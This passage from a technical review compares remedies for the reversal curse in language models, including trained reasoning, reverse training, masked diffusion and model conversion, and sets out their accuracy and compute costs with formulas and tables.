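1. **Learning the facts.** The model is fine-tuned on invented facts, mixed with its original training data for following instructions and reasoning, so that it keeps those skills.
2. **Learning what a search looks like.** A second model writes examples of someone trying to remember an answer, including mistakes and corrections. It knows the right answer, and the researchers discard any example that ends in a wrong one.
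3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model reasons and answers, and training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

The examples in the second stage follow a rule suited to facts stored in only one direction. When thinking about a person or thing, the imaginary reasoner may recall only facts whose subject is that person or thing. If those facts don't lead to an answer, the reasoner guesses other candidates and checks what it remembers about each. The researchers used only ten questions to produce examples about a hierarchy of categories, and 974 questions for reinforcement learning.

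The hierarchy data consisted of two sets of 7,140 documents each, with different invented names. The model learned the facts in both sets, but the researchers applied augmentation and reinforcement learning only to the first, so they could test whether a remedy gives the model a skill or only adds particular facts. The comparison models were also trained with reinforcement learning on the first set, but without written reasoning, and this training improved them considerably.

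Each question asked for all valid answers. The F1 score combines the share of the listed answers that are right with the share of the right answers that appear in the list. Chaudhry and colleagues show the scores mainly in graphs, with this pattern:

| Test | First body of facts | Second body of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Reasoning far above augmentation, and close to having the data in the prompt | Reasoning about as good as before; augmentation no better than plain fine-tuning |
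| Non-strict reversals | Reasoning far above augmentation | Same pattern as for syllogisms |
| Strict reversals | Augmentation above reasoning | Reasoning above augmentation, but far below having the data in the prompt |

Reasoning works well on syllogisms and non-strict reversals because each step can follow a stored fact in the direction it was trained. Augmentation did better on strict reversals in the first body, probably because the added text contained the exact facts tested. It lost this advantage in the second body, where nobody had written those facts out.

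The second body is a fair test of transfer to new facts, but not to very different ones. Its hierarchy had the same depth and branching as the first's, with new names and a different kind of property for five of every seven categories. To prevent leaks, the researchers gave each body its own opening phrase in the prompt, which kept the second body's categories out of the reasoning that reinforcement learning rewarded.

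### Proposing and checking a name

A strict reversal has no chain of facts for a model to reason through. On questions about fictitious celebrities, the plain fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts at each one. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low. Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better.

The researchers publish one successful attempt, in which the model has to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It first lists 22 other people, recalls what each is known for, and rejects them. Then it thinks of Dominic Mullins, recalls that he is the diver, and eventually gives his name. Throughout, it recalls descriptions from names, which is the direction it learned, and never goes from the description to the name. Its written reasoning is therefore a rough version of Bayes' rule.

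The strategy fails if the model never produces the right name, and models tend not to produce names that they never had to output in training. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore included 120 training examples that asked for a random name from the list of 120.

A simple calculation shows how quickly errors add up. Suppose there are $n$ names and the description gives no hint, so the model tries up to $K$ different names in random order and stops at the first apparent match. It recognises the right person with probability $r$ and wrongly accepts any other with probability $f$. The chance of a correct answer is

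$$P = \frac{r}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-f)^{i-1}$$

With 120 names and $r = 0.9$, this gives:

| Wrong matches per name | Trying 25 names | Trying all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 53% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% |

Chaudhry and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when they check facts against their own memory. Even in the successful attempt, the model attributes a restaurant chain to a woman, then to a man, and then corrects the mistake. Searching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. If a model has memorised facts about 100,000 people and has no hint, trying 120 of them gives about a one in 800 chance of including the right one. Real descriptions usually narrow the field, but they would have to narrow it a lot for the search to work reliably.

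### Reasoning about real facts

Reasoning seems to help more with real facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't directly recall, with especially large gains on reverse questions. However, questions about real facts are rarely strict reversals, because models can often work out the answer from other documents.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning improves accuracy even on simple questions that need no chain of inference. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation alone, although accuracy fell again when the filler was very long.

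The other cause was the related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When the researchers removed any that gave away the answer and put the rest in the prompt, the model recovered most of the gain with reasoning switched off. Related facts can't help much with Daphne Barrington, because the model knows only one fact about her. Reasoning that contained false facts was also much more likely to end in a wrong answer. This is a particular risk when the model proposes and checks names, because it may misremember something about each candidate.

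Models may not yet use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions and found that, by default, they don't do their best reasoning to recall facts. It also reports that reinforcement learning improves this, as Chaudhry and colleagues found for invented facts.

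### Is the reversal curse trivial to fix?

Some readers of the original paper thought that fixing the reversal curse required no new architecture. They raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, where Berglund and colleagues had presented their results in a post titled *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, argued in the discussion that a model stores "A is B" as a one-way lookup, and said he could think of no way to make it symmetric. Another commenter asked why developers couldn't reverse the text during pretraining. The commenter argued that models run one way only because people train them that way, and that reversing half of the inputs might have little downside. After the first results on reversed data came out, a commenter concluded that the curse was "probably trivial to fix".

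One reply was that reversed text would work but was "side-stepping the problem". One of the paper's authors also expected backward training to help, but defined the curse as a model's failure to infer the reverse fact when it has never seen B before A in a document. Supplying the reversed order lets the model give the reverse fact without inferring it.

This reply assumes that a better learner wouldn't need the reversed order. In a separate comment, one of the paper's authors guessed that people also learn in one direction, and can recall a fact both ways only because they rehearse it both ways, say by repeating "casa, house, casa, house". If so, augmentation may be closer to human learning than it seems.

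A more practical reply is that, in experiments, augmentation helps only with the facts that someone augments. Chaudhry and colleagues found no benefit on their second body of facts. They didn't test reverse training, but Golovneva and colleagues found a similar result for it. They took a model pretrained on text in both directions and used ordinary fine-tuning to teach it about new celebrities. Although the model had seen a trillion tokens of backward text in pretraining, it scored only 0.0% on reverse queries for names and 0.3% on those for descriptions. When they also reversed the fine-tuning text and kept names whole, the score for names rose to 78.3%.

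This seriously limits augmentation that relies on a language model to write inferences, because each new document needs new inferences. It matters less for reverse training, since a short program can cut any text into random segments. A developer can therefore apply the method to every document a model learns from.

The forum reply's objection also applies to many of the proposed new losses. Any-order losses and masked fine-tuning also require training on the reverse prediction for each fact. Nothing suggests that a model trained this way would reverse a fact it later learned by ordinary next-token prediction. Only the designs that tie together an entity's roles as source and target try to meet the objection by deriving the reverse fact from the forward one.

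The objection is largely right about the practical problem of strict reversals. Reversed data works and is easy to produce, which makes it a strong baseline for any new loss. It is weaker on queries that give only one of many details, as with the birth dates, and it requires extra compute. But the objection doesn't hold for latent generalisation as a whole, because syllogisms and multi-hop questions need more than reversed text.

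## What the changed objectives and architectures cost

A new loss or architecture could have four advantages over reversed data or written reasoning. The model could learn more facts from each document, use less computation in training, use less computation per answer, or keep more of its ordinary ability. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Masked fine-tuning can take a lot of computation even when there are very few documents to learn. Pan and colleagues found that it doesn't need paraphrases, which plain fine-tuning needs even after many passes through the data. But the masked model that reproduced the hockey article processed up to 82 million tokens, including masked copies, to learn 94 articles that contain fewer than 12,000 tokens in total.

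### The sixteenfold estimate

The best-known cost estimate for masked diffusion comes from Nie and colleagues, in the same 2024 paper that tested a diffusion model on the fictitious celebrities. They trained diffusion and autoregressive models of many sizes, with budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. They estimated the computation as

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Their collection of 627 billion tokens was large enough that no model had to see the same text twice. For each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve of the form $L = a\,C^{\alpha}$ to these best losses. The two kinds of model had nearly the same exponent $\alpha$, so the gap between them stayed constant as budgets grew. Diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

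Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the measurement with about 1,700 models. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied grokking.) Their diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much computation as the autoregressive ones when scored in the same way. At $10^{20}$ operations, their fitted curves give a loss of about 2.38 for autoregressive models and 2.83 for diffusion models.

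Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The usual diffusion loss averages over random orders of filling in tokens, but these models normally fill in the token predicted with the most confidence first. When Wang and colleagues scored the same trained models in that order, the multiple fell to 12.8.

They then changed the models to use block diffusion, which splits a text into short blocks, generates the blocks from left to right, and uses masking only within each block. Combining this with a network that processes clean and masked tokens in separate parts cut the multiple to between 3.0 and 7.8, depending on the block size.

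However, small blocks also remove predictions that reversal needs. If the source is in an earlier block than the target, the model always predicts the source before it can see the target, as in next-token training. Suppose a four-token source comes directly before a four-token target, and the fact can start anywhere relative to the block boundaries:

| Tokens per block | Training computation (autoregressive = 1) | Chance that one block holds the whole fact |
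|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | 100% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 16 | 6.3 | 56% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 13% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0% |

With blocks of four tokens, the model never sees any of the target when it predicts the first token of this source. Wang and colleagues measured loss and performance on general benchmarks but didn't test reversal, so the effect on reverse accuracy is unknown. They also note that nearly all large diffusion models now use blocks, commonly of 4 to 32 tokens. LLaDA was trained on whole texts, so its reversal scores may not carry over to these newer models.

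### Separating the loss from the network

In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue and colleagues compared the next-token and any-order losses in the same causal network, so differences in attention couldn't affect the result. They trained one model the size of GPT-2 Small from left to right and another in random orders, giving the network the position to predict next.

The any-order model learned much more slowly at first. By the chain rule, the lowest achievable loss is the same for every order, so the any-order loss must be harder to learn. Xue and colleagues also trained models on one fixed order each, and a fixed random order was still much slower to learn than left-to-right, so having to learn many orders at once is at most part of the reason. Shuffling tokens only within short blocks gave a speed between those of the left-to-right and random orders.

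*Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) suggests that much masked training is wasted because many masked tokens have too little visible context to determine them, so the gradient mostly reflects which words tend to occur together.

Using left-to-right order for 10% of the training examples recovered some of the lost speed. The model improved greatly at left-to-right prediction and somewhat at any-order prediction. This mixture looks promising for reversal, since the other 90% of examples still train predictions in other orders.

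A drawback of causal attention in any-order training is that the network's prediction can change with the input order of the visible tokens, even when each token keeps its position label. A bidirectional network doesn't have this problem. For a text of $n$ tokens, the causal network has about $e \cdot n!$ different predictions to learn, compared with $n\,2^{n-1}$ for the bidirectional one. With ten tokens, that is 9.9 million compared with 5,120. The causal network had higher perplexity, but averaging its predictions over several input orders closed the gap.

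In return, the causal network generated text about 25 times faster than SEDD, an earlier diffusion model with bidirectional attention, because it reuses its calculations for earlier tokens while SEDD reprocesses the whole text at every step. With plain sampling over 1,024 steps, its text was worse, with a perplexity of 136.4 against SEDD's 81.6, but the two were about equal with more cautious sampling. The largest models had 350 million weights, and the tests measured perplexity and speed, not recall of facts.

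### When data are scarce

The sixteenfold estimate assumes an unlimited supply of new text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, studies the case where training has to repeat the same text. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes.

On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made such models worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. To describe the declining value of repeated text, Prabhudesai and colleagues used an existing formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text:

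$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique training tokens, $E$ is the number of passes, and $R$ is a fitted constant that is larger when repetition stays useful for longer. The fitted value of $R$ was about 32 for autoregressive models and 513 for diffusion models. Training for 100 passes over the same text is therefore about as useful as training once on 31 times as much fresh text for an autoregressive model, and 91 times as much for a diffusion model.

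With enough computation, diffusion overtakes autoregressive training. The crossover comes at

$$C_{\text{crit}}(U) = 2.12 \times 10^{1.956} \times U^{2.174}$$

For 100 million tokens, $U = 10^8$ and the formula gives $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A model with 500 million weights uses $6 \times (5 \times 10^8) \times 10^8 = 3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per pass, so it would reach that total after about 160 passes.

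Reaching the crossover with ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computation. For a trillion tokens the formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{28}$ operations, roughly 200,000 times what it took to train LLaDA. That figure can't be taken literally, because it is a huge extrapolation from 100 million tokens, but it does suggest that the advantage matters mainly for small collections that a model reads many times. Fine-tuning on new facts is such a case, although the formula describes models trained from scratch.

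### Getting the data advantage without diffusion

Later work reproduced most of this advantage in autoregressive models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* trained models with 0.6 billion weights on 3 billion tokens, for 120 passes. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks was, in per cent:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with masked inputs | 48.0 |
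| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, with strong weight decay | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, with dropout in the feed-forward blocks | 51.3 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Like weight decay, it is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. Masking the inputs, another form of regularisation, matched diffusion, but dropout and weight decay both did better.

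*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares diffusion and autoregressive models with both standard and strong weight decay. At the standard value of 0.1, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for its autoregressive counterpart. Strong weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the autoregressive one. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about level. The original comparison had therefore used an autoregressive model with too little regularisation.

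Masking still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss on a masked copy of each text, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method needs two passes through the network for each batch instead of one.

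With regularisation, an autoregressive model can match diffusion's loss on scarce data, but this doesn't train it to predict a source from its target. An experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues is more relevant to reversal. They trained autoregressive models on text in several fixed orders, so the models also had to predict some earlier tokens from later ones. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes over the data came close to diffusion's.

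The argument that diffusion learns more from scarce data is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2025. The reason to use diffusion for reversing facts is that it trains the model to make the reverse predictions.

### Converting an autoregressive model

Developers can avoid most of the cost of diffusion training by starting from an autoregressive model. Conversion usually replaces causal attention with bidirectional attention and continues training on masked text. It also has to account for the fact that an autoregressive model predicts the next token at each position, while a diffusion model predicts the token at that same position. According to *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), early methods did this by shifting the outputs by one place.

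Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, compared the costs of several models. All of these except LLaDA started from autoregressive ones:

| Model | Training tokens for diffusion | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 130,000 |
| Dream 7B | 580 billion | about 17,100 (estimate) |
| Efficient-DLM 8B | 500 billion | about 16,900 (estimate) |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | 65 billion | about 1,900 (estimate) |
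| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | about 1 billion | 768 |
| BYOD, from Llama 3.1 8B | at most 0.1 billion | 3.2 |

The GPUs differ, so the hours are only roughly comparable. BYOD needs so little compute partly because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, a method called LoRA.

The low-compute conversion damaged the models' ordinary abilities. Across four models, average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell by 10 to 23 percentage points. Qwen2.5 solved 89.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, before conversion and 29.6% afterwards. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less and sometimes rose, but the conversion data included training questions from several of those tests.

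Dream shows that a conversion that uses a lot of compute can produce reverse recall, but BYOD's benchmarks don't test reverse recall. BYOD hides only the answers during training. He and colleagues did the same for most of their fine-tuning of LLaDA, which afterwards almost never reversed facts about chief executives. It would be risky to assume that a few hours of conversion are enough to produce reverse recall.

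Other low-compute conversions keep more of the left-to-right order. In *Efficient-DLM* (2025), LoRA training with block-wise attention beat full training with attention across the whole text, but was 7.63% behind full training with block-wise attention. The paper's table of block sizes suggests that reducing compute this way may also weaken reversal.

Diffusion models can also be harder to correct later. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied a standard method for editing facts to diffusion models and comparable autoregressive ones. One-token edits worked in both. As the new answer got longer, the edits failed much more often in the diffusion models, because these models generate an answer through partly masked stages, and the method hadn't optimised the edit for those stages.

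### The cost of an answer

With 16 times as much pretraining, Nie and colleagues' 2024 diffusion model matched an autoregressive one on a conversation benchmark while running 1.4 times as fast. Taking more steps could improve its answers but made it 1.4 times slower. Wang and colleagues cite newer figures of about 2.5 times the speed at similar accuracy for open-weight models, and up to 10 times for commercial ones.

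A model can generate text faster while doing more computation. If it fills a block of 32 tokens in eight passes, it processes 256 positions, compared with 32 for an autoregressive model. It can still finish sooner because autoregressive generation spends much of its time moving weights from memory, which leaves the GPU's arithmetic units partly idle.

Whether a new loss uses less computation than written reasoning depends on how many questions people ask. A model with $N$ weights uses roughly $6N$ operations per token in training and $2N$ per token when it generates text. Suppose a remedy needs $T$ extra training tokens and saves $R$ tokens of reasoning per answer. It breaks even after $Q$ answers, where

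$$6NT = 2NRQ, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \frac{3T}{R}$$

If each answer would otherwise need 1,000 tokens of reasoning, training on the 41 million tokens of masked copies for the 94 Wikipedia articles saves compute overall only after about 120,000 questions about those articles. For Dream's 580 billion training tokens, the threshold is about 1.7 billion questions. A popular model may answer that many questions, but few of them will depend on reverse recall.

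This estimate leaves out the compute used for attention and for training the model to reason. It also assumes that both methods are equally accurate, but reasoning is much less accurate on strict reversals.

### The remedies side by side

The scores in this table come from different tests and scoring methods, so small differences between them mean little. "Unknown" marks entries without a known measurement.

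| Remedy | What it changes | Largest model tested | Best reverse accuracy | Extra training cost | Extra cost per answer | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM-U | Loss and network | About 100 million weights | 100%, invented records | Learns reverse recall late; multiple unknown | Unknown | Weaker forward recall on Wikipedia facts |
| Masked diffusion | Loss and attention | 8 billion | 99%, celebrities (word overlap) | 3 to 18 times for the same loss | Depends on the number of steps | Edits to long answers often fail |
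| BICO | Fine-tuning loss and attention | 13 billion | 72%, celebrities | Unknown | None | Doesn't recover descriptions |
| Shuffled phrases | Order of the training text | 7 billion | 100%, celebrities | A second model divides every sentence | None | Lower forward accuracy in one test |
| Masked fine-tuning | Prompts in fine-tuning | 8 billion | 100%, celebrities (word overlap) | About twice the tokens per pass | None needed | Often recites whole passages |
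| JEPA with memory layers | Loss, output and layers | About 61 million | Works on invented names; score not comparable | Unknown | Unknown; needs a way to write out names | Needs marked concepts |
| Identity Bridge | Added sentences | 1 billion | Nearly 50%, invented couples | Several extra sentences per fact | None | Suits only one-to-one relations |
| Looped layers | Network | 2.6 billion | Strict reversal unknown | Grows with the number of loops | Grows with the number of loops | Too many loops lower accuracy |
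| Retrieval with an oracle | Added memory | Small transformer | High, invented facts | Input four times as long | Input four times as long | Real retrievers may miss the right text |
| Reverse training | Training text | 7 billion | 99%, celebrities | Twice the tokens | None | Slightly lower benchmarks at equal computation |
| Written inferences | Training text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nearly 100%, celebrities | A model writes the inferences | None | No help with other facts |
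| Trained reasoning | Training and answering | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low in one attempt, celebrities | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning | Long written reasoning | False memories can mislead it |

Several remedies score 99–100% on the fictitious celebrities, so that test can no longer be used to rank the best ones. The computation they need could distinguish them, but none of these studies compares a new objective, data augmentation and reasoning at equal computation. Three come closest. Golovneva and colleagues matched computation, but only between reverse and ordinary training. Pan and colleagues compared masked fine-tuning with paraphrases and reverse training, but chose the best checkpoint from each run instead of fixing the amount of computation. Chaudhry and colleagues compared augmentation with reasoning but did not test a new objective.
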